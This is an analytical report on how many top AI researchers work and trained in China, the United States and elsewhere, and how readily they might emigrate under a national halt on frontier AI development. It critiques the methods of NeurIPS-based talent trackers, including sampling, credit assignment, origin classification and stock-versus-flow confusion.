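# Where Top AI Researchers Train and Work, and How Readily They Could Move

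## Why the location of researchers matters to a national halt

In a national halt on AI, a government legally stops the development of AI beyond a set level of capability or training scale but allows existing and narrow systems to stay in use. No country has tried one. Such a law would mostly bind people and companies inside the country that passed it. What advanced AI development could the rest of the world still do, and would the stopped researchers move there to do it?

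The effect of a national halt depends largely on where researchers already work. Most work in China or the United States. Of the authors at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. American labs also rely heavily on people who were born or studied abroad, some of whom might be able to move to another country.

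### What a halt stops

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a detailed treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff fear that AI far better than people at every mental task would cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more computation than a high threshold. Runs between that threshold and a lower one would need approval and monitoring, and runs below the lower one would be unrestricted. People could keep using today's chatbots, and work on specialised systems such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would continue. A national law would need similar provisions.

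The draft also forbids research into better training methods, so it restricts researchers as well as machines. Better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed limit on computation grows weaker as long as anyone, anywhere, keeps improving them. If one country halted alone, researchers who moved abroad and continued their work could undo part of the halt, even if no chips crossed a border. They might not have to move. Scher and colleagues anticipate that a company in one country could hire an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

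Milder proposals can sound like a halt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants companies to take more time to make their models safe, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) states that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The American and British bills to ban superintelligent AI described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) come closer to a halt.

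In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that halting alone may be the easiest first step for the United States. An American halt would use up the country's lead over its rivals, but it would give time to negotiate a wider halt, and the sacrifice would show other governments that Washington was serious. They do not expect it to last unless other countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after around six months. They base that estimate on a comparison of the two countries' models and do not account for researchers who leave American labs and help close the gap.

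### What a frontier lab needs

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains models at or near the best level reached anywhere. The two main stages of the work are pretraining, which builds a general model from an enormous body of text and other data, and post-training, which makes that model useful through further, usually cheaper, rounds of training. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* argues that much of the difficulty lies in combining the pieces. A lab can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but it can hardly enlarge the small group that makes the final decisions on a model's design and data. A big organisation may do plenty of good research and still fail to combine it into a model. So a country can have many capable AI researchers but lack the few who have assembled a frontier model before.

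Building an advanced AI model takes computing power, data and people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares how well a government could control each. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and withhold them, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy once published. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a state may do about it. People, unlike chips, can also decide to leave the country.

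Researchers who left would take know-how with them, meaning whatever a team must know to train a frontier model, written down or not. The unwritten part, called tacit knowledge, passes mainly through working together. A bread recipe gives the flour, the water and the oven temperature, but a baker learns when dough has been kneaded enough by working beside another baker. In a frontier lab, tacit knowledge might include a sense of which early signs of trouble in a long training run call for a restart. The written part is of limited use without the tacit part. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that no set of instructions is ever complete and that interpreting one usually takes tacit knowledge.

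People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Economists have documented "learning by hiring", in which a company gains technical know-how by recruiting engineers from a better-informed one, and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) applies the idea to AI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the people at frontier organisations as a small, dense network. It traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had drawn its staff mainly from Google Brain, a Google research group.

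It is less clear how far this applies to moves between countries. According to the same economic literature, the knowledge inventors spread by changing jobs stays highly local, so a move between two companies in San Francisco is only weak evidence about a move from San Francisco to Beijing. A country can also gain know-how without researchers moving there. Chinese researchers who had stayed in China built the DeepSeek models that drew worldwide attention to the Chinese lab in 2025, according to a Hoover Institution paper cited by Semafor (2025) in *Reports: US losing edge in AI talent pool*.

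### Birth, training and workplace

Terms like "Chinese researchers" and "American talent" often conflate where people were born, where they trained and where they work. A researcher might be born in Malaysia, earn a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California, and then take a job in London. The main trackers of AI researchers would list this person's country of origin as China, because they define origin by the first university degree. This definition is convenient because CVs usually list degrees and seldom birthplaces, but the country of the first degree can differ from both birthplace and citizenship.

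Where researchers work, where they were born and where they trained matter to a halt for different reasons. Workplace largely determines whose law would stop them and which colleagues have been learning from them. Birthplace matters mostly because it often determines citizenship, and citizenship determines where a person may live without a visa. Training gives researchers a language, friends and former supervisors in a place, and it seems to affect where they would consider moving. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of published AI researchers, found that China, France and Switzerland were especially popular with those who had taken their first degree in the same country or nearby. Those answers are old and record only what people said they would consider, so they are better evidence that training draws people toward a place than of how strongly it does so today.

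Counts of researchers measure either a stock, the number of people in a place at one time, or a flow, the number who move in a given period. Publications sometimes present stocks as flows. The Carnegie Endowment's "balance of talent flows" between the United States and China, for example, compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in America with the number of American-origin researchers working in China, which are both stocks. Someone who moved fifteen years ago counts as much as someone who moved last spring, so the ratio cannot tell us how many people move in a year.

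Both the stock and the flow of researchers matter to a halt. The stock is the number of people the law would stop. The flow in ordinary years is a starting point for guessing how many would leave, though the halt would itself change people's reasons for leaving, and nobody has observed by how much.

### The two quantities to estimate

The practical question depends on two shares. The first, *K*, is the share of the world's frontier know-how held by people who work in the halting country on the day the halt begins. The second, *D*, is the share of those people who would leave and continue frontier work elsewhere within a stated period. *D* excludes people who stop doing frontier work, because a researcher who goes home to teach undergraduates adds little to the frontier abroad, and one who stays and turns to permitted medical AI adds nothing to it.

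Before the halt, the rest of the world holds 1 − *K*. If the people who leave carry an average amount of know-how each, then afterwards the rest of the world holds

1 − *K* + *KD*.

The last term is the loss, and it grows with both *K* and *D*. With a large *K* and a small *D*, a halt would idle most of the world's frontier know-how. If *D* were also large, much of that know-how would move abroad, and each extra percentage point of departures would add more to the loss than it would in a country that held little. Where *K* is small, neither the halt nor the departures matter much, because most frontier work was already happening elsewhere.

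I should not be read too literally as arithmetic: know-how does not divide this neatly.

The formula is only approximate. Ten people who built a model together might bring a foreign lab nearly all the knowledge it lacked, while ten people from ten different teams might bring only fragments, or things the lab already knew.

### Why people disagree

Some see concentration as leverage, because if most frontier development happens in one country, that country's government can stop most of it. Barnett and Scher note that a short American pause could take advantage of this. They call human expertise a "critical node" and ask whether immigration law should encourage experts to come to the halting countries and stay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would use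 the pause to buy time, show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would slowly resume development. That fallback depends on *D*, since a country can only resume quickly if its researchers are still there.

Others see a mobile, largely foreign-born workforce as the weak point. The evidence for this view comes from writing about competition between countries and companies, and little of it concerns halts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that visa restrictions and delays since 2018 have left many Chinese researchers in America unsure of their future, and that several well-known ones have returned to China. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that labs struggle to keep elite researchers even with enormous pay and vast computing resources. Changing employers is much easier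 than changing countries, but people who leave one frontier lab for another usually want to do more of the work that a halt would forbid, which could make them readier to emigrate than their past moves suggest.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the related ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This objection would hold even if no researcher emigrated, as long as those states had enough know-how of their own, but departures would strengthen it.

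Others think people matter less than chips. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that Washington could easily stop a whole company from moving by blocking the transfer of its chips, money and intellectual property. Individuals might still get out, but what they had memorised would probably not be enough to compete with the companies that stayed. This seems right if those companies keep working, but a national halt would stop them too. Researchers who left would then only need to be useful to a foreign lab that already had chips, which is much easier than competing with active American companies.

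Finally, AI systems may be taking over the research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, a country's capability will depend less on how many human experts it has and more on its access to strong models and chips. It also complicates the usual design of a halt, which leaves existing systems in use. When Scher and colleagues proposed this, they judged that the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the path to superintelligence very much. Today's systems are better at research, and a researcher who moved abroad might keep using them unless the halting country also cut off foreign access.

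## Deciding who counts as a top researcher and which country they belong to

No country keeps a register of the people who could help train a frontier model. To estimate *K* and *D*, an analyst has to start from another list, usually of people with papers at a leading AI conference, and then decide which country each person comes from and which one they work in. These decisions can change a country's share by several percentage points, and sometimes change which country ranks first.

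Most published figures come from one series of studies. MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, published the first Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020, using authors from NeurIPS 2019, and repeated it for NeurIPS 2022. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the method. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment, continued the series with NeurIPS 2025. The Economist published a separate analysis of NeurIPS 2025 in March 2026. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts active AI researchers in general, not only top ones. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's totals.

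| Count | Who is in it | How they got in | Whom the design favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, NeurIPS 2019 | 675 authors of 175 papers | Random sample of papers | Authors with many papers |
| MacroPolo, NeurIPS 2022 | 867 authors of 186 papers | Random sample of papers | Authors with many papers |
| Carnegie Endowment, NeurIPS 2025 | Over 10,000 of 25,677 authors | A full career history online | People who keep such histories complete |
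| The Economist, NeurIPS 2025 | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 papers | Sample of papers | Authors with many papers |
| Digital Science | 51,000 people in China, 14,000 in the United States | Active in AI research | Countries with many researchers of any standing |

### Which list to start from

MacroPolo chose NeurIPS because it is selective and its papers concentrate on neural networks and deep learning, the techniques behind most recent progress. This choice favours people who invent and publish methods. It leaves out many of the engineers who keep long training runs going on thousands of chips, whom frontier labs also need. MacroPolo acknowledges a debate over whether a country gains more from elite researchers or from a large workforce of AI engineers, but doesn't take a side.

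Another option is to rank papers by how often other papers cite them. MacroPolo rejected this because survey articles attract citations easily and some groups inflate their totals by citing one another. It adds that studies using citations tend to credit China with a much larger share of AI research, especially when their threshold is low enough to include more than 100,000 papers.

Broad headcounts differ even more. Digital Science counts far more AI researchers in China than in the United States. A 2025 report on AI research over the previous decade gives almost the same figure for China, 52,000, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025). But Asia Business Daily, apparently describing the same report, ranks the United States first. If it is the same report, it counts more than 52,000 researchers in the United States, compared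 with Digital Science's 14,000. The gap must come from different definitions of an AI researcher, and neither total is much help in estimating how many people could work at the frontier.

### What "top" means

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. That percentage is close to the share of submitted papers the conference accepts, not the share of researchers who get one accepted. Many researchers never submit to NeurIPS, and those who do may submit several papers. If each paper had an independent 25% chance of acceptance, someone with four submissions would have a 68% chance of having at least one accepted.

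The conference has also grown, so the group that the trackers call "top" now comes from about four times as many papers as in 2019. By the trackers' figures, it accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. It did not become much easier to get into. The acceptance rate rose from 21.6% in 2019 to about 26% in 2022, and was just under 25% in 2025 by KrASIA's figures (5,290 papers accepted out of 21,575). KrASIA's count of accepted papers may be lower than the trackers' because it leaves out smaller tracks.

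This matters for *K* because there is no reason to think the number of people who have assembled a frontier model grew at the same rate as NeurIPS. A country that adds thousands of competent new authors gains share in the trackers even if none of the few hundred most experienced people moves.

A stricter definition counts only researchers who wrote one of the few papers NeurIPS selects for oral presentation, a group MacroPolo treats as the top 2%. MacroPolo traced all 955 people who wrote the 190 papers selected in 2022, so this part of its study has no sampling error. But reviewers choose these papers for their scientific interest, and an elegant theoretical paper may come from people who have never trained a large model.

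### All authors or first authors

In most AI papers, the first author did the largest share of the work and is often a doctoral student, while a supervisor is listed last. Counting only first authors therefore favours universities and young researchers. Counting all authors, as the NeurIPS trackers do, includes supervisors but also people who contributed very little, and it favours countries and companies that work in big teams.

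Papers now have more authors, so the same number of papers yields more "top" researchers. MacroPolo's samples have 3.9 authors per paper for 2019 and 4.7 for 2022, and The Economist's sample for 2025 has between six and seven.

Sampling papers also favors people who wrote more of them. A laboratory head with five accepted papers is five times as likely to be in a random sample of papers as a student with one. The Carnegie Endowment counted 25,677 authors, only 4.4 per paper, presumably because it counted each person once however many papers they wrote. If so, its 2025 figures give less weight to prolific authors than the 2022 figures beside them.

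Some statistics count institutions instead of people, and their results depend heavily on how credit is divided. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports on computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's analysis of more than 5,000 papers at another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. When every institution on a paper got a full credit, mainland China had about 44% and the United States about 32%. When they shared one credit, the two countries were nearly tied, at 28.1% and 28.3%.

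Suppose four Chinese universities write one paper together and an American university writes another alone. If every university gets a full credit for its paper, China gets four of the five credits, or 80%. If the universities on a paper share one credit, each country gets half. Full credit therefore favours countries whose institutions often write papers together. Part of the gap in Lopushanskyy's figures may arise because the 44% is a share of the total for the top 50 institutions, while the 28.1% seems to cover all institutions. When Lopushanskyy ranked institutions by first author alone, Tsinghua University still came first, but with 174 papers instead of 332.

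### A random sample or everyone who can be traced

MacroPolo drew papers at random and then looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. The main weakness of this method is the small number of people it covers. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the true value will usually (19 times out of 20) lie within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the result. In the 2019 sample, 59% of the 675 authors worked at American institutions, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*. The formula gives 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/675) ≈ 0.037, or about 4 points either way, so the true share was probably between 55% and 63%.

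This is too optimistic, because MacroPolo drew papers and not people. Co-authors often work in the same building, so the fourth author of a paper adds less information than a stranger would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of authors per paper and *ρ* measures how alike co-authors are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always work in the same country. With *m* = 3.9 and a guess of 0.5 for *ρ*, the 675 authors are worth only about 280 independent people, and the margin grows to about 6 points. MacroPolo itself states a margin of 7 points, which is what one gets by treating each paper as a single observation.

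Margins of error are even wider for subgroups. Fewer than 200 people in the 2019 sample had a first degree from China, so any percentage of them, such as the share who stayed there, is uncertain by about 7 points even before the correction for co-authors.

Carnegie China's study has the opposite problem, a large sample that is not random. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the data came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang processed the data with AI coding tools, had people check the results, and traced 10,280 authors from first degree to current employer. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. But the study included only authors with complete histories, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

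A modest difference between countries in how often authors fill in the form could distort the results more than all the sampling error. If 36% of all NeurIPS authors really worked in China, and 45% of them had complete histories compared with 37% of authors elsewhere, the study would trace about 40% of all authors and find that 41% of those it traced worked in China. Both figures match what the study found. If authors in China were less likely than others to have complete histories, the true share would be above 41%.

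We can only guess which countries this bias favours. A professor may not bother to list a degree from thirty years ago, while a student who will soon need a job has good reason to list everything. That would favour countries with young researchers. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West, so a bias toward China seems somewhat more likely than one against it.

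The Economist's analysis offers a rough check because it covers the same conference by a different method. It found that 51% of authors had started out in China, 凤凰网 reports, while Carnegie China found 57%. A sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of at most 4 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference. Yet both studies put the share of Chinese graduates who stay in China at close to 70%. This could happen if Chinese graduates were more likely than others to have complete histories, wherever they now work. The sample would then include too many of them, but the percentage who stayed in China would be about right. There are other possible explanations, including differences in how the studies treated people with several papers.

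Bias in the figures on where researchers work would be fairly easy to test for by comparing the workplaces of traced and untraced authors, because every paper lists its authors' institutions. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) used those listings to cover all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Bias in the figures on origin is harder to detect, because there is no such list of first degrees.

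### Assigning an origin

Sheehan and Zhuang call the first degree "a rough proxy" for country of origin, and there is some evidence on how rough.

Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, studied 1,757 people who had finished AI doctorates at leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. They classified anyone with a first degree from outside the United States as an immigrant, then surveyed the graduates about where they were from. Among those who replied, this method correctly classified 98% of natives but only 81% of immigrants, because it missed immigrants who had come to America as children or for college.

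The errors run almost entirely in one direction, so they do not cancel out. By first degree, 52% of the whole group were immigrants. If the label worked equally well for everyone in the study, a true share *t* would satisfy

0.52 = 0.81*t* + 0.02(1 − *t*),

which gives *t* ≈ 0.63. The real share of immigrants may thus have been nearly two thirds and not half. Only 14% of the graduates the researchers contacted filled in the survey, so the correction is itself uncertain, but the trackers probably understate how many researchers in America were born elsewhere.

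The trackers count both someone who arrived in America at age four and someone who arrived at eighteen as American in origin. How much this matters depends on what the figure is used for. The first person, if they have an American passport, may have no more reason to leave during a halt than anyone else, but the second may still hold only a Chinese passport and need a visa to stay.

The same rule inflates China's retention rate. A student who leaves Shanghai for an American college and never returns does not count as Chinese in origin, and so is not counted among the researchers who left China.

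Classifying people by name or ancestry is worse for this purpose. Asia Business Daily describes a ranking in which more than half of the world's top 100 AI researchers are Chinese, including those outside China. Such a count can group a third-generation Californian with someone who left Beijing last year.

### Assigning a workplace

Many AI researchers have two employers. Kaiming He, a leading expert on computer vision, is a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. MacroPolo assigns each person to one workplace, using the email address on the paper. This probably favours universities, since a professor who works part-time for a company may well keep using the university address. Praas and colleagues instead count every active affiliation, so someone with two employers would appear under both. They note that the number of such authors is growing.

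The choice has little effect on country totals when both employers are in the same country, but it has a large effect on employer rankings. Stan reports that the three leading workplaces in Carnegie China's data are Peking University, Tsinghua University and the South Korean university KAIST. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua comes first and Google second in the ranking by Praas and colleagues.

MacroPolo recorded both where a person works and where the employer has its headquarters, which can differ when a company has offices abroad. An employee of the Chinese company Tencent in California, for example, has the United States as current country and China as headquarters country. The current country usually matters more for a halt, because people are subject to the law where they work. The headquarters country still helps in judging who could move easily, since a company with offices in several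 countries can transfer its own staff.

These studies count students as working in the country where they are enrolled. A doctoral student at Stanford counts as working in the United States, although that student may have no job offer there and a visa that will run out. The studies also treat borders differently. MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China, while Lopushanskyy listed it separately, with 7.7% of the total.

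### Labs that publish little

A count of conference authors leaves out researchers who don't publish. This omission skews the count because employers publish at different rates, and companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that AI researchers who move from universities to industry publish less and patent more.

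The people most relevant to a halt are therefore among the most likely to be missing from conference counts. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models closed, and someone who has spent three years on pretraining there may have no recent papers, while a student with one clever paper on a small model counts in full. Since the leading closed labs are American, conference counts probably understate the American share of frontier know-how, perhaps by a lot. A bigger sample of NeurIPS authors would not help, but author lists from the labs' own reports are a better place to look for these people.

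### Two figures for 2022

Estimates of where top researchers worked in 2022 differ. Sheehan and Zhuang, citing MacroPolo's study, write that 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Carnegie China's comparison for the same year and conference puts the shares at 46.4% and 27.1%, according to the more exact figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The reason for the difference is unclear.

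If Carnegie China had simply dropped people whose workplace was unknown, every country's share would have risen in proportion, and China's would have gone from 28% to about 31%, but it fell slightly. Assigning researchers to the country of their employer's headquarters instead of their office would move the figures in the direction observed, because American companies employ many researchers in places such as London and Beijing. A new sample of 2022 authors might do the same, since two random samples of MacroPolo's size could easily differ by 4 points.

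The size of the fall in the American share of top researchers depends on the baseline. Carnegie China puts the share at 34.2% in 2025, which is 12 points below its own figure for 2022 but only 8 below MacroPolo's figure of about 42%. China's share rose by about 13 points on either baseline. Until someone explains the gap between the two 2022 figures, it is safest to give the American fall as 8 to 12 points. MacroPolo's summary of the 2022 results also gives 42% for a separate measure, the share of top researchers worldwide who work outside their home country.

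### A checklist for any talent statistic

- What did people have to do to get on the list, and how many did it that year?
- Does the percentage refer to people, papers or institutions, and who gets the credit for joint work?
- How many people are in the exact group described? A study of 10,000 may have only 50 from a small country.
- What share of the people could the study trace, and was that share similar in every country?
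- Does "Chinese" or "American" refer to birthplace, citizenship, first degree, ancestry or employer?
- Do students count as workers, and does Hong Kong count as China?
- If the figure shows a change over time, did the same method produce both ends of it?
- Which frontier labs have staff who would never appear?

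## Where leading researchers train and work

In 2019, well over half of the authors at NeurIPS worked in the United States and about a tenth worked in China. By 2025, more worked in China than in the United States. The 2019 figures below come from MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), with some of the origin shares taken from China Banking News's report of them. The 2022 and 2025 figures come from the Carnegie Endowment. Their decimals are from a Korean news report on the study, 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), except those for workplaces in 2022, which are from The Information. "Europe" excludes the United Kingdom, which MacroPolo and Carnegie both count separately.

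| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 10.6% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in Europe | 10.2% | not reported | 6.9% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree from Europe | 18% | 7.2% | 6.4% |

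The 2022 column differs from MacroPolo's own results for that year, in which 42% of authors worked in the United States. 헤럴드경제 reports that the Carnegie figures for 2022 include 1,460 researchers with Chinese first degrees, more than the 867 people in MacroPolo's whole sample. The newer study therefore seems to have recounted 2022 with its own sample, which may explain the difference. That sample would be roughly 3,150 people if 1,460 is 46.3% of it. If the study used the same method for both years, its 12-point fall in the American share since 2022 is a fair comparison, and a better one than the 8-point fall from MacroPolo's baseline. The 2019 and 2022 figures would then come from different methods.

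That change may matter a great deal for Europe. The table shows Europe's share of origins falling from 18% to 7.2% in three years, yet MacroPolo named only India and Canada as origins in relative decline over the same period. The workplace figures also conflict. MacroPolo found that Europe became slightly more popular as a workplace between 2019 and 2022, which implies a 2022 share above 10%, while the Carnegie Endowment's finding that it was slightly more popular in 2025 than in 2022 implies a 2022 share below 7%.

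This may be partly because the newer study assigned people to their employer's home country. According to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, most top researchers in Europe who work outside universities are at American companies, for instance at Google DeepMind in London or Google's laboratory in Zurich. Counting them under the United States would lower Europe's share.

The American share could have fallen without people leaving, because NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If papers divide between countries as authors do, the American contribution grew from about 1,240 papers to about 1,990 even as its share fell, and China's grew from about 720 to about 2,360. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers in America whom the Carnegie Endowment followed from 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

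### Why China's share rose

Only 118 foreigners in the 2025 sample, about 1% of it, work in China. China's share of researchers by workplace is therefore close to its share by origin multiplied by its retention rate, the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China. That rate rose from 56.6% in 2022 to 68.7% in 2025.

2022: 0.463 × 0.566 ≈ 26%

2025: 0.574 × 0.687 ≈ 39%

If the retention rate had remained at its 2022 level, the 2025 result would have been about 32%. So roughly half of China's gain came from its universities producing a larger share of NeurIPS authors, and the other half from more of those graduates staying.

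The first half reflects the size of Chinese higher education. China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, 凤凰网 reports. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) found that nine of the ten universities that educated the most NeurIPS 2025 authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of all authors and MIT, the leading American university on that list, for 1%.

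Retention has changed even more since 2019, when MacroPolo found 34% of Chinese-origin researchers in China and about 56% in the United States. By 2025 only 21% were in the United States. Some of this change comes from researchers returning to China, but most comes from researchers who never left. Among Chinese-origin authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. But about three fifths of Chinese-origin authors now do their graduate studies in China. If the other two fifths went abroad, returners account for about 11 percentage points of The Economist's 68% retention rate. At the 2019 rate of return, retention would still have been about 62%.

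The Carnegie Endowment attributes the higher retention to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the study, adds that pay at Chinese AI companies is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). These explanations are plausible, but the data only record where people work, so they cannot show how much each cause contributed.

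### Who stays in America

The United States keeps 89% of the researchers who earned their first degree there, the highest rate in the study's comparison. South Korea keeps 77%, China 69% and Europe 60%. Europe's rate would probably be higher if the study counted Britain as part of Europe, since a German graduate who takes a job in London seems to count as a loss.

The American rate is less reassuring about a halt than it looks, because researchers with American first degrees are a minority of those the law would stop, and the rate comes from a period when they could do frontier work at home.

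Based on the counts in 헤럴드경제, the sample's American workforce splits roughly into thirds by where people earned their first degrees. Of the 3,514 people in the sample who worked in the United States, 1,214 had an American first degree, about 1,250 had a Chinese one, and about 1,050 had one from elsewhere.

In 2019 the American and Chinese groups made up 31% and 27% of the total, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025), a commentary by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Whether the Chinese-origin share of researchers in America has risen or fallen since 2022 depends on the baseline. The Carnegie Endowment reports that it rose by 4 points between 2022 and 2025. But ITIF uses a 2022 figure of 38%, taken from MacroPolo's charts, and by that measure the share would have fallen by about 2 points. The present level, a little over a third, is more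 certain than the trend because The Economist also arrived at 35%.

### Institutions and smaller countries

Peking University and Tsinghua University now rank first and second among the institutions where NeurIPS authors work. Google was first in 2022 and is now seventh. American institutions held eight of the top ten places in 2022 and four in 2025, while Chinese institutions went from two to five. The remaining one in 2025 is KAIST in South Korea, which rose from fifteenth to third.

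The ranking has also shifted toward universities. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all in the top ten in 2022, and only Google remains. All of a university's doctoral students count toward its rank, so a large graduate school does well even if nobody there has worked on a frontier training run.

Singapore's universities have risen quickly, with the National University of Singapore moving from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. The country employs 2.6% of the sample, nearly as much as the United Kingdom with 3.0%. In 2022, by contrast, MacroPolo reported that Singapore had lost 65% of its top researchers since 2019, though MacroPolo's samples for small countries were tiny.

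South Korea employs 4.7% of leading researchers, almost all of them its own graduates. The study's percentages imply that only about 35 of these 487 researchers are of foreign origin. The group is unlikely to move abroad in large numbers, but the country also has little recent experience of integrating foreign researchers.

Europe is more open. It is the origin of about 660 researchers and the workplace of 706, so it takes in slightly more people than it loses. Over 40% of those who work there took their first degree elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless describes Europe as faltering, because its share of origins has shrunk and both ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top institutions. In MacroPolo's earlier samples, the great majority of European jobs were in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and France, and Britain and Switzerland depended heavily on foreigners.

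Most top AI researchers from India work in other countries. The share of top researchers who come from India fell from 8% in 2019 to 6.2% in 2022 and 4% in 2025, and no Indian institution made the ranking in either of the last two counts. However, more Indian researchers seem to be staying. Almost none of those in MacroPolo's 2019 sample worked in India, compared with a fifth in 2022.

### Two figures that look like migration

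The Carnegie study's "balance of talent flows" was a ratio of two headcounts, with 30 Chinese-origin researchers in America for every American-origin researcher in China. News reports can easily make this ratio sound like a count of moves. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) states that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in America in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. The researchers were counted in 2025 but did not necessarily move that year.

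The ratio is also fragile because so few American-origin researchers are in China. With about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in America, a ratio of 30 to 1 implies about 42 American-origin researchers in China. The 2022 ratio of 46 to 1 implies about 10, compared with about 464 Chinese-origin researchers in America. Three more Americans in China in that sample would have lowered the ratio to 36 to 1, so the apparent improvement in China's position since 2022 could be largely chance.

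The study also gives the United States a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. This sounds like a year's migration, but each number is just the people who work in a country minus the people who took their first degree there. For a sample of 10,280:

United States: (34.2% − 13.3%) × 10,280 ≈ 2,149

China: (40.6% − 57.4%) × 10,280 ≈ −1,727

The small differences come from rounding. With the exact counts for China, 4,174 − 5,903 gives −1,729. Someone who left Shanghai for a doctorate in 1998 and has lived in California since then adds one to the American gain "in 2025". The totals also depend on how many authors the study traced. If the study had traced all 25,677 and found the same percentages, the American gain would have been about 5,360, even though no more people had moved.

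Stocks can still show how much departures would matter to each country. MacroPolo calculated what would happen if every Chinese-origin researcher in America had to leave and returned to China. On the 2019 figures, the United States would have lost 29% of its top researchers, and China would have more than doubled its own number. On the 2025 figures, the United States would lose more, about 36%, but China would gain only 30% because it already has so many. This is an extreme case, not a forecast, but it suggests that departures to China would now add proportionally less to its pool of top researchers, at least in headcount.

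### A second count of the same conference

The Economist repeated MacroPolo's method on 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and came close to the Carnegie results on most points. It found that 51% of authors had started out in China and 12% in the United States, while 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. It put China's retention rate at 68%. It also found that, for the first time, more papers had a lead author in China than in the United States or Europe. Its country chart seems to count one lead author per paper, since the entries add up to nearly the number of papers accepted. If so, China had 2,152 lead authors and the United States had 1,810, or about 37% and 31% of the total.

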